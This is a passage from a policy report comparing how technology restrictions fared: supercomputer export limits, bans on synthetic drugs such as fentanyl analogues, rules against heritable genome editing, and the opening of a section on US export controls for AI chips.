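Late in 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Officials also had to check each of these computers after delivery. The President could raise this threshold only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

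The notice rule gave officials a chance to use intelligence about buyers that exporters did not have. But 2,000 MTOPS was less than half the speed that Goodman and colleagues had considered uncontrollable two years earlier, so the rule covered many fairly ordinary machines. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some of them for computers that were no longer advanced enough to need controlling. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was still where the buyer said it was, but scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what the machine was being used for. China did not agree to inspections until 1998.

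GAO was even more critical of the 1996 decision to relax the limits. It objected that the Stanford study offered no real evidence that computers below its lower line were uncontrollable. The study also had not examined how countries of concern would use faster machines, although this was part of its assignment. In a companion report, GAO found that the administration had assessed this only for nuclear weapons. Approved licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in fiscal 1997, and exporters had sent 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences in less than two years.

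GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what "available" meant. GAO looked for foreign suppliers and found few. American companies dominated the market, two of the three Japanese competitors reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and Japan and Germany had their own controls. Commerce replied that foreign supply was an outdated Cold War test, because American machines were now so common that buyers could get them indirectly. Both could be right, since a restricted buyer doesn't need a foreign manufacturer if a dealer will resell an American workstation. But GAO had a good point about evidence, because neither the study nor the government had measured how many computers were reaching restricted buyers.

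By December 2000 GAO also wanted to abandon MTOPS, which it considered a poor measure of what computers could do. The Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, agreed in their reviews. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on fast computers, but the 1997 law prevented him. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

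In December 2005 the Wassenaar members changed the unit of measurement to weighted teraflops, which count trillions of high-precision calculations per second, adjusted for the type of processor. The United States adopted the new measure in 2006 and has raised the limit several times since. Critics had warned that the change would only replace one measure of speed with another. Governments still had to keep revising the limit, as they later would with limits on AI chips and AI training.

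### What the limits still denied

Goodman and colleagues called the controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring a Western supercomputer and using it. But Gallagher and colleagues judge that Cold War efforts to deny advanced conventional military technology had limited success. Galeev and Sastry list several smuggled computers but still think CoCom broadly worked. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, since Gallagher and colleagues were judging a much wider range of goods, and supercomputers were among the easiest to control because there were few of them.

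Ordinary machines were catching up by 1995, but at least 250 computers installed around the world were still faster than anything on the uncontrolled market. Their makers usually sold them directly and sent staff to install and maintain them, which gave the makers a good idea of what customers were doing. Someone who smuggled in such a machine had to do without the maker's support and training, and risked being caught whenever it broke down.

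Countries that built their own computers faced a similar handicap. India's weather bureau bought a Cray in 1986, but the safeguards kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by these conditions and by the price of foreign machines, built their own supercomputer, the Param, from commercially available Western processors and introduced it in 1992. Russia and China also built parallel machines with Western chips. But manufacturers explained the technical problems of new chips to their biggest customers first, and the software for making hundreds of processors work together was hard to write. GAO reported estimates that Russia was three to ten years behind the West, though its economic problems were also to blame.

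Lewis thinks this kind of delay did not justify the restrictions, because they encouraged China to build its own chip industry. The Indian example supports part of his argument, since the safeguards clearly gave engineers a reason to develop an alternative. It is harder to show that China would have invested much less if the United States had sold it computers freely, because China had started work on its first supercomputer in 1978, long before export controls used MTOPS.

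The value of the delay also depended on what the buyer already knew. In 1998 the Energy Department found that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions, because China had test data to put into its simulations. India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, so they could make better use of machines with 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, a range that ordinary workstations had already reached. A country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

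## Synthetic drugs: many small laboratories and bans that chase new compounds

Governments could keep track of supercomputers partly because few companies made them. Synthetic drugs, which chemists make from other chemicals instead of extracting them from plants, can come from many more suppliers. China alone has between 160,000 and 400,000 companies that make or distribute chemicals, according to the Brookings Institution. Most of them could make fentanyl, an opioid painkiller much stronger than morphine, and many operate without legal approval or hide behind shell companies.

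Drug makers can also get around a list of banned substances by making a small change to a drug's molecule that keeps much of its effect. Governments have therefore moved from banning named drugs to banning anything similar, and then to banning whole families of molecules or anything with a certain effect.

### From scientific journals to the street

Between 1984 and 2011, John W. Huffman, a chemist at Clemson University in South Carolina, and his team made 460 synthetic cannabinoids, which act on the same receptors in the body as cannabis. Huffman never meant to design recreational drugs. The team had a $2 million federal grant to study those receptors, which help regulate appetite, pain and inflammation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist's research produces a dangerous high* (2011). They published their results in scientific journals.

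Around the end of 2008, a German blogger told Huffman that one of his compounds, JWH-018, had turned up in Spice, a product that shops sold as herbal incense and customers smoked. The Florida broadcaster WGCU (2019) reported that someone had apparently taken the recipe from his research and mass-produced the compound in China.

Wiley, Marusich and colleagues, including Huffman, noticed in *Hijacking of Basic Research* (2011) that the makers of these products had chosen the compounds that bound most strongly to the receptor responsible for the high. This is only circumstantial evidence that the makers read the journals, but it is hard to explain otherwise. Huffman later looked for compounds that would relieve pain without intoxicating anyone. To do that, scientists had to work out which compounds acted on which receptor, and their published answers were just as useful to someone who wanted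 the intoxicating ones.

The nitazenes, another group of opioids, took much longer to reach the street. The Swiss company CIBA developed them as painkillers in the 1950s, but no country ever approved them, according to *Nitazenes*, a summary by the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The Conversation reports that few people outside specialised research remembered them until they appeared as street drugs in 2019. A government that wanted to prevent this by restricting publication would have had to act some sixty years before the problem arose.

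### Banning named substances

Schedule I, the strictest of the five schedules in American drug law, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. In March 2011 the DEA temporarily put five synthetic cannabinoids in Schedule I, including three of Huffman's. A spokeswoman said the agency didn't have the resources to study all 460 of his compounds, let alone other chemists' work. Products made with the other compounds remained technically legal.

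A list of banned drugs is useful because sellers, scientists and judges can all check whether a substance is on it, and because officials have to produce evidence against each drug before adding it. But officials usually start collecting this evidence after people have begun taking the drug. Some sellers also keep selling drugs after they are banned. Wiley and colleagues bought herbal products in North Carolina after the 2011 ban and found at least one of the banned compounds in them.

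Lists can still work against the drugs they name. The Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019) reports that China had banned 25 variants of fentanyl one at a time by April 2019, and that American seizures of a variant fell after China banned it, according to DEA data. But makers could switch to a variant China had not yet listed.

### Banning whatever is similar

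Congress tried to solve this problem in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, usually called the Federal Analogue Act. It lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I drug if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Prosecutors must also show that its effect is similar or stronger, or that the seller claimed or intended such an effect. The Act applies only to substances meant for human consumption, which gave sellers a reason to label their products as not for human consumption.

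The Federal Analogue Act doesn't specify how similar a compound must be to a controlled drug to count as an analogue, and chemists disagree. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado heard experts contradict each other about one drug's structure and ruled that the Act was too vague to apply to it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also prove that the defendant either knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

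These requirements protect people from going to prison for selling something they couldn't have known was illegal, but they also make the law slow to use. The Government Accountability Office's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) explains that prosecutors must prove the necessary elements in each criminal case. A conviction therefore doesn't settle the drug's status for the next seller.

### Banning a whole family

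In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put a whole class of fentanyl variants in Schedule I. It defined the class by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule. A substance with any of these changes was illegal even if nobody had made it yet. Prosecutors had to show only that the molecule fitted the description and did not have to prove its effect.

China adopted its own class-wide control on 1 May 2019, after President Trump pressed for it during trade negotiations. China's definition covers four kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, but American officials told GAO that it is slightly broader than the US definition and includes some of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

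A class ban based on structure can cover harmless substances, because similar molecules don't always have similar effects. Scientists have found two fentanyl variants with no potential for abuse, and the US government left them out of the banned class. It can't make such exceptions for substances nobody has tested. A class ban can also miss dangerous drugs with a different structure. For example, the fentanyl ban doesn't cover nitazenes, which have similar effects.

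### Banning an effect: Britain's law of 2016

Britain went furthest with the Psychoactive Substances Act, which came into force on 26 May 2016. It banned the production and supply of any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. A seller can't avoid the ban by changing the molecule if the new version still has this effect.

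Without exemptions, such a broad ban would cover coffee, so Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, along with activities such as health care and research. It did not ban possession outside prisons. Sellers of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, argued in court that the gas was an exempt medicine, or that it was not psychoactive as the Act defines the term. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments.

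The ban was very successful against shops. According to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018), police identified 332 retailers that had stopped selling these drugs and 31 head shops (shops selling drug paraphernalia) that had closed within six months. Of 104 British websites that appeared to sell the drugs before the ban, only 3 were still active in August 2017. Older laws also contributed, however. In Scotland, an enforcement operation in October 2015 had almost ended the retail trade before the Act took effect.

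Use also fell. In England and Wales, the number of people aged 16 to 59 who said they had taken one of these drugs in the past year dropped from 244,000 in 2015/16 to 143,000 in 2016/17. Among those aged 16 to 24, the share fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent. The fall is probably real, and not just a sign that people became less willing to admit use, because almost all of it came from people who admitted using other illegal drugs and so had little reason to hide this one. Users also reported higher prices and more difficulty finding the drugs, which suggests the ban helped cause the fall.

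The survey covered households, so it missed prisoners and most homeless people. Many of these users switched from shops to street dealers. In English prisons and other secure institutions, the number of adults in treatment for these drugs rose by a third in a year, from 3,609 to 4,816. The Home Office found no significant change in use among children under 16, or in the use of nitrous oxide.

Evidence about harm is even more mixed. Doctors' telephone enquiries to the National Poisons Information Service about these drugs were already falling before the ban, from 669 to 464 a year, and fell to 143 in the year after it. Deaths involving the drugs fell from 42 to 30 in England and Wales but rose from 125 to 304 in Scotland. The Scottish increase came mostly from etizolam, a sedative, and most of the people who died had also taken other drugs, such as heroin. The ban can't easily explain both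 trends, and the English and Welsh numbers are too small to support strong conclusions.

The government had also hoped to end the "cat and mouse" cycle of new drugs replacing banned ones. Its forensic laboratories identified 8 new substances in 2015/16 and 8 more in 2016/17, although they tested a small and changing selection of samples. The Home Office suggested that makers still had a reason to avoid drugs on Britain's older banned list, which carried heavier penalties. Makers also sold to countries without a blanket ban.

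*Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by Transform, a charity that campaigns for drug law reform, described the review as an admission of extensive failure. That is fair for the contest between bans and new compounds, but it gives too little weight to the fall in adult use. Transform also claimed that use among homeless people had not fallen, but the evidence was mixed. In a small survey of homeless users in Exeter, for example, the share who took these drugs regularly fell from 61 to 25 per cent between July 2016 and February 2017.

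### New drugs across Europe

European countries reported 48 new psychoactive substances for the first time in 2011 and 101 in 2014. The number then fell to 98 in 2015, 66 in 2016 and 51 in 2017. The European Union's drugs agency suggested that national bans and Chinese enforcement may have contributed to the fall. Britain's ban can't have started it, since it took effect in mid-2016.

Countries reported another 50 new drugs in 2025, according to the European Union Drugs Agency, which now monitors 1,050 (EUDA, 2026). That is about one new drug a week, roughly the same rate as in 2017. These figures count kinds of drug and don't measure how many people take each one, so they are better evidence of substitution than of harm.

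### Fentanyl after China's ban

Before 2019, many Chinese companies sent finished fentanyl directly to the United States. Some experts doubted that the class-wide ban would reduce the supply and warned that production might move to Mexico (Berger, 2019, *Amid fentanyl crackdown, Mexico risks 'balloon effect'*).

Chinese traders largely switched to selling Mexican criminal groups precursors, the chemicals from which they make fentanyl. Brookings describes how these groups have more recently also bought "pre-precursors", the chemicals used to make precursors. British exporters had similarly evaded a ban by shipping machines in pieces. A government can add each precursor to its list, but many of these chemicals have lawful uses, and producers can often make the same drug by another route.

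China's ban probably caused much of the fall in direct shipments, since the same traders changed what they sold soon after it took effect. China had also tightened its checks on mail, which may explain some of the fall. Some Chinese fentanyl was already reaching the United States through Mexico before the ban, so the ban seems to have sped up an existing change.

There is also some evidence that the class bans discouraged new variants. GAO found that American law enforcement encountered fewer fentanyl variants that the DEA had not listed individually, but it did not establish why. The American and Chinese bans came fifteen months apart, which makes their effects hard to separate. Neither ban gave traffickers a reason to stop making ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal to sell without authorisation. If every variant carries a similar risk of punishment, traffickers have little legal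 reason to make one instead of ordinary fentanyl.

American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, kept rising after the bans and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. The annual rate then fell by more than a third by the end of 2024, according to *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a paper published in *Science* in January 2026. The paper suggests that a major disruption in the fentanyl supply explains much of the fall, and that Chinese government actions may have caused the disruption. It also found a similar fall in Canada, according to Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026).

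Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* disputes this. Other proposed explanations are better services for drug users and the earlier deaths of many of the people at highest risk. Even if the *Science* paper is right, the fall began four years after China's class ban, so the ban alone is unlikely to have caused it.

It is even harder to attribute the appearance of nitazenes to the ban, because American dealers often mix them into fentanyl and so are not simply using them as a replacement. The timing does fit, since nitazenes appeared on the street in 2019, the year of China's ban, which gave illegal laboratories an obvious reason to look for opioids outside the fentanyl family. The general pattern of substitution is clearer. EUDA describes a "reactive replacement strategy" in which producers switch chemicals to evade controls.

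### Why governments widen these bans instead of repealing them

Each new compound gives officials an argument for a wider ban. When traffickers turned to compounds that weren't on the American list, the attorneys general of all the states complained to Congress that the scheduling system lagged behind. Few lawmakers concluded that the list should be abolished. Congress extended the DEA's temporary ban on fentanyl-related substances as a class several times, as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* recounts, and made it permanent in July 2025. Letting it expire would have meant listing compounds one by one again while tens of thousands of people were dying each year.

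Repeal also has no powerful commercial supporters like Britain's machine makers or the American software companies. The shops that sold Spice had little political influence, and traffickers can't lobby openly. Civil rights groups do oppose the class ban, and told GAO that it could lead to long sentences for trace amounts, convict people over substances that may be harmless, and worsen racial disparities in sentencing. But these harms fall mainly on defendants, who rarely get much public sympathy.

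A ban that works only partly can also be worth keeping. Britain's law failed in prisons but removed the drugs from ordinary shops, and repeal might have brought them back. The British government later told Parliament that it had no plans to change either of its drug laws substantially, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*.

### What the bans cost researchers

Schedule I status makes a substance harder to study as well as to sell. American researchers need approval from their institution, their state and the DEA. The government will normally move a drug out of Schedule I only if someone produces evidence that it has a medical use or no potential for abuse, but scientists need access to the drug to produce that evidence. A class ban extends this problem to substances nobody has studied, some of which might be useful medicines.

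Between 2018 and GAO's 2021 report, the DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the banned fentanyl variants. This record shows the agency was willing to allow the work, but it doesn't count any researchers the paperwork discouraged from applying. Researchers complained to GAO about how long approval took.

Congress tried to reduce these burdens in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act) of 2025, which also made the class ban permanent. The new procedures cover research on Schedule I drugs generally. A qualifying researcher who is already registered to study a Schedule I or II drug can start work on a different Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the Attorney General. If a qualifying researcher has no registration, the government has 45 days to grant one or begin formal proceedings to refuse it.

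The Act also removes some smaller obstacles:

- Colleagues at the same institution can work under one researcher's registration, unless the government objects within 30 days.
- One registration can cover several sites in the same city or county if one institution controls them all.
- A registered Schedule I researcher whose substance is newly added to the schedule can continue working if he applies for permission within 90 days.
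- Researchers can make small quantities of a drug for their studies without a separate manufacturing registration.

A study qualifies for the faster procedures if it involves a drug that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared for investigational use, or if the Department of Health and Human Services, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs conducts or funds it. A company that has reached clinical trials can meet the first condition, but a privately funded chemist at an earlier stage usually meets neither and still has to use the ordinary process, even though early research would show whether an untested variant is dangerous, harmless or useful.

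## Heritable genome editing: a restriction that has mostly held

Bans on heritable genome editing have so far worked much better than bans on synthetic drugs, which rarely stopped chemists from making them. Heritable editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, or of the egg or sperm that form it, so that the child can pass the change on to descendants. Only three children are publicly known to have been born from edited embryos, all from one Chinese experiment in 2018, although many laboratories and clinics have most of what they would need to attempt heritable editing.

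### Cheap tools and thousands of clinics

The best-known editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, pairs an enzyme that cuts DNA with a short piece of RNA that guides it to a matching sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a new version the scientist supplied. Any molecular biology laboratory can order the ingredients. To edit an embryo, a scientist injects them into the egg along with the sperm, or soon afterwards. The embryo then grows in a dish for five or six days before a doctor transfers it to the womb, as in ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

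Thousands of clinics worldwide offer IVF. It accounted for about 96,000 US births in 2023, or 2.6 per cent of the total, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. The article also cites an estimate by the scientist Lucas Harrington that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Harrington later co-founded a company to develop the technology, so his estimate may be optimistic, and it presumably excludes the research needed to make embryo editing safe.

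The clinic is the nearest thing to a chokepoint. Someone who wants to edit embryos needs eggs, a skilled embryologist and a doctor to carry out the transfer, and in most countries the doctor could lose their licence for taking part.

### Bans that came before the technology

Many countries banned heritable changes before anyone could make them with much precision. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights, did so in 1997. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* describes a survey from around 2014 of 14 countries that allowed research on embryonic stem cells. Thirteen of them prohibited changes to the human germline (eggs, sperm and early embryos). *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* points out that most of these laws don't mention gene editing, because legislators wrote them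 before it existed. Their general wording could still cover new techniques, much as a class-wide drug ban covers new compounds. It also helped that no industry yet existed to oppose the bans.

In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. These ranged from criminal laws to guidelines with no legal force. Seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though five of them allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it. The other 31 had no clear prohibition, so a clinic looking for a legal gap could have found one.

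Britain bans the reproductive use of edited embryos but licenses the research. In 2016 its fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, allowed a team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos to study early development. Researchers can't keep an embryo growing for more than 14 days. Clinics can transfer only "permitted" embryos, which can't have edited DNA, and breaking this rule carries a prison sentence of up to ten years. Nobody can lawfully work on human embryos without a licence, so the regulator also knows who has the relevant skills.

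### The American budget rider

The United States has no federal criminal ban on heritable genome editing. Since December 2015, Congress has restricted it through a rider, a condition attached to a yearly spending bill. Anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy as such a test. The applicant can normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

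The rider blocks this process at the first step. The fiscal 2026 version (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025) bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research that involves deliberately creating or modifying an embryo to carry a heritable change. Under the rider, the application counts as never received and the exemption can't take effect, so an applicant can't treat the agency's silence as approval.

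Private companies need the FDA's permission for a trial no matter who funds it, so they can't avoid the rider by refusing federal money, as they could avoid the gene-splicing rules of the 1970s. But the rider doesn't cover experiments on embryos that nobody plans to implant. A separate law bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos, which leaves this work to private donors, investors and some states. American companies can therefore legally develop most of the technology, but they can't implant an edited embryo.

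Congress has to renew the rider every year. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, left it out of his bill. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that he agreed to restore it after hearing from colleagues, as a safeguard until the committees that write health policy dealt with the question. Nita Lowey, another senior Democrat, complained that the rider blocked every application regardless of merit, but she accepted it too.

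Those committees haven't replaced the rider with a permanent law. The fiscal 2026 spending act became law on 12 November 2025 (Bill Sponsor, *House Bill 5371*, 2025). The House passed its fiscal 2027 version in June 2026 with the rider still in it (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). Congress had finished none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began in October, and a stopgap law runs until 11 December (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). Stopgap laws normally keep the previous year's conditions, so the rider probably remained in force. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own agriculture and FDA bill in November, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

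### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. He wanted to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells, in their embryos so that the children would resist infection later in life. The embryos had no genetic disease to correct. Clinics could already wash sperm to keep a father from infecting his child, so the medical case for taking the risk of editing was very weak.

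China's official rules against implanting edited embryos depended on hospitals and ethics committees to apply them. The court that tried He Jiankui found that he had forged documents to get past the ethics review. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*, he had also given false information to doctors, who unknowingly implanted edited embryos in two women. The doctors might have refused if they had known, so the clinic could have worked as a chokepoint. He evaded the rules because nobody independently checked his paperwork.

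The journalist Antonio Regalado, rather than the authorities, uncovered the experiment in November 2018, when he found an entry for it in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls in online videos, and a few days later told a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong that a second woman was pregnant. Several American scientists had known of his plans or the first pregnancy. Some had advised him against the experiment, but none raised a public alarm.

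The results He presented were poor. One twin had changes in both copies of CCR5, but the other had a change in only one, which would probably not protect her from HIV. Neither had the natural variant that makes some people resistant. There were also signs of mosaicism, in which some of a person's cells carry an edit and others don't.

On 30 December 2019 the court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Makowski's *China Sentences Gene-Editing Scientist to Three Years in Jail*. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* reports that the authorities also banned him for life from reproductive medicine. His colleague Zhang Renli got two years and a fine of 1 million yuan, and Qin Jinzhou got a suspended sentence of 18 months. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified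 Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* reports that all three pleaded guilty and that the court confirmed the second pregnancy had produced a third edited child. He Jiankui was free by April 2022.

Editing embryos was not a crime in itself, so prosecutors had to charge the men with practising medicine illegally, since none of them was a qualified doctor. An amendment to China's criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. The government issued new ethics review rules in 2023, but Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, objected that they did too little about privately funded work outside conventional research institutes.

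### Mitochondrial replacement in Britain and Mexico

Mitochondrial replacement, a related technique, shows what can happen when one country licenses a heritable change and another blocks it. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. To avoid passing these on, an embryologist moves the chromosomes from the mother's egg, either before or just after fertilisation, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child gets about 0.1 per cent of its DNA from the donor and the rest from its parents. The technique doesn't edit any genes, but a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

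Britain's Parliament legalised the procedure in 2015, after years of scientific reviews and public consultation. The regulator licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017 but still had to approve each patient, and it had approved 35 by July 2025. That month the Newcastle team reported the births of eight children to seven women. Five had no detectable faulty mitochondrial DNA. The other three had levels of up to about 20 per cent, well below the level that usually causes disease, though doctors will need to follow them for years.

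The US FDA applied the rider to mitochondrial replacement as well as to genome editing. John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. His team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were "no rules". The baby was born in April 2016, less than four months after Congress first passed the rider and before Britain had treated any patients. In 2017 the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the procedure in the United States. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece also used it, mostly to treat infertility, for which the evidence of benefit was weaker.

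The rider kept the last step of this work out of American clinics but didn't stop the rest. Britain's licensing system was slow, but it produced follow-up data on a group of children treated under the same rules, whereas a family that goes abroad for treatment can easily disappear from the record.

### Start-ups and the call for a moratorium

In 2025 three American start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies, according to Undark. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York. Preventive, Harrington's company in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

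Origin is still at the laboratory stage, testing which editing tools can correct disease mutations in stem cells taken from donated embryos. Tie told NPR that she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to drop the rider (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Other companies may not wait for Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked for countries that might allow the work, including the United Arab Emirates. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises governments and companies, told NPR that her main fear was "genome-editing tourism."

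In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance is a trade association, and many of its members develop treatments that edit a patient's blood or liver cells. The patient's children don't inherit these changes, but another scandal over edited babies could damage the members' business. The established industry wants this restriction and only a few small companies oppose it, whereas Britain's machine makers and America's software firms campaigned against the restrictions on their products.

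### Why almost nobody has done it

*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes human genetic engineering as a plausible case of a technology that people resisted despite a large incentive, but the group hasn't investigated the case. There are several other possible explanations for the restraint. There may also be more than the three known edited children, since an edited child looks like any other. He Jiankui was caught largely because his team registered the trial and he wanted recognition. A more discreet clinic might have escaped notice.

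Poor safety is probably the main reason the restriction has held. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt 2026) describes research from 2020 which found that cutting an embryo's DNA with CRISPR could make the embryo lose a whole chromosome. Mosaicism, in which an embryo's cells differ genetically, also makes edits hard to check, because a clinic can test only a few cells before transferring the embryo and the rest may be different. A doctor whose edits badly harmed a child could expect lawsuits and the end of their career, even in a country with no ban.

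The technique is improving. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026 Dieter Egli of Columbia University, who had led the 2020 research, reported base editing in early embryos with no chromosome damage that his team could detect. The team delivered the editor as a ready-made protein, after finding that the messenger RNA used in earlier work harmed the embryos. They still call clinical use premature in their preprint. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist in Los Angeles, had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier, but she told Hunt (2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*) that the new research made it a possibility again.

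Small demand is the next best explanation, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can use embryo selection. A clinic makes several embryos by IVF, tests them and transfers an unaffected one. If one parent carries a single copy of a dominant mutation, such as the one for Huntington's disease, each embryo has a one-in-two chance of being free of it, so a couple with five embryos has a 97 per cent chance of at least one unaffected embryo. If both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease such as cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a three-in-four chance of being unaffected. Editing is the only way to have an unaffected child who is genetically related to both parents in the very rare cases where every embryo would inherit the disease, for instance because both parents have cystic fibrosis.

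Selection can still fail for people who produce few embryos. With two embryos, the first couple's chance of getting an unaffected one falls to 75 per cent, and an unaffected embryo may not lead to a birth. NPR interviewed a couple in this position. The woman has an inherited condition that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF had produced one healthy embryo, and they lost the pregnancy. Their need is real, though they aren't neutral witnesses because they have also invested in Origin.

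Demand for enhancement could be far larger. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, believes enhancement is the start-ups' real goal, though Tie denies this of her company. They couldn't offer much at present, because height and intelligence depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and editing even one letter of DNA safely is difficult.

The law seems to affect where the work happens more than whether it happens. American law treated embryo editing and mitochondrial replacement alike, but doctors took only mitochondrial replacement abroad, even though dozens of countries had no clear ban on either. The most likely reason is that it was closer to working and met a need that embryo selection often couldn't. The law still matters to investors and to clinics with a reputation to protect. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited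 embryos, but said he would seek official approval. The health ministry called this premature, and he has reported no pregnancy since.

Professional norms are the hardest to separate from safety concerns, because scientists have mostly opposed heritable editing on safety grounds. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of statements by scientific and ethics bodies, found that most opposed it "at the current time". The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's experiment as irresponsible, but according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, they also thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Several prominent scientists responded in *Nature* by calling for a moratorium. These norms have some force, because a company needs skilled embryologists and few of them want a reputation like He's. But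 the scientists who knew about He's plans didn't report him.

Better evidence would come from cases where one of these conditions changes and the others don't. If base editing proves safe in animals over several generations and clinics in countries without bans still don't offer it, norms or weak demand must matter more than safety. If they start offering it within a year or two, safety was the main obstacle and the law had little effect outside the countries that enforce it. If Congress repealed the American rider and the FDA still received no serious applications, that would suggest the rider had been blocking very little. Clinics could help measure demand now by counting the couples who finish several rounds of embryo testing without an unaffected embryo and asking how many would consider editing. The effect of norms would be easiest to see in hiring. If well-funded companies in permissive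 countries can't recruit experienced embryologists even after the safety data improve, professional disapproval is a barrier.

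## AI chips: controls at the narrowest point of supply

Companies and laboratories in many countries develop AI, but training an advanced model requires thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms supply. When the United States began restricting these chips in 2022, Nvidia, an American company, designed most of the chips used for training, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactured nearly all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, could make the machines that print the finest circuits.

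Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them and search buildings for them. One server holding eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, and the largest models need tens of thousands of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI.

Ordinary export controls would not have covered chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to China. The United States therefore relied on its foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology or software, as every advanced chip factory does.

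### Thresholds, and chips designed to fall below them

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and equipment for making them, to China. Like the earlier limits on supercomputers, the chip rule used a performance threshold. It covered only chips that met two conditions.

The first condition was a score of at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 4,992. The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. This mattered because developers split the training of a large model across many chips,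 which must constantly share results.

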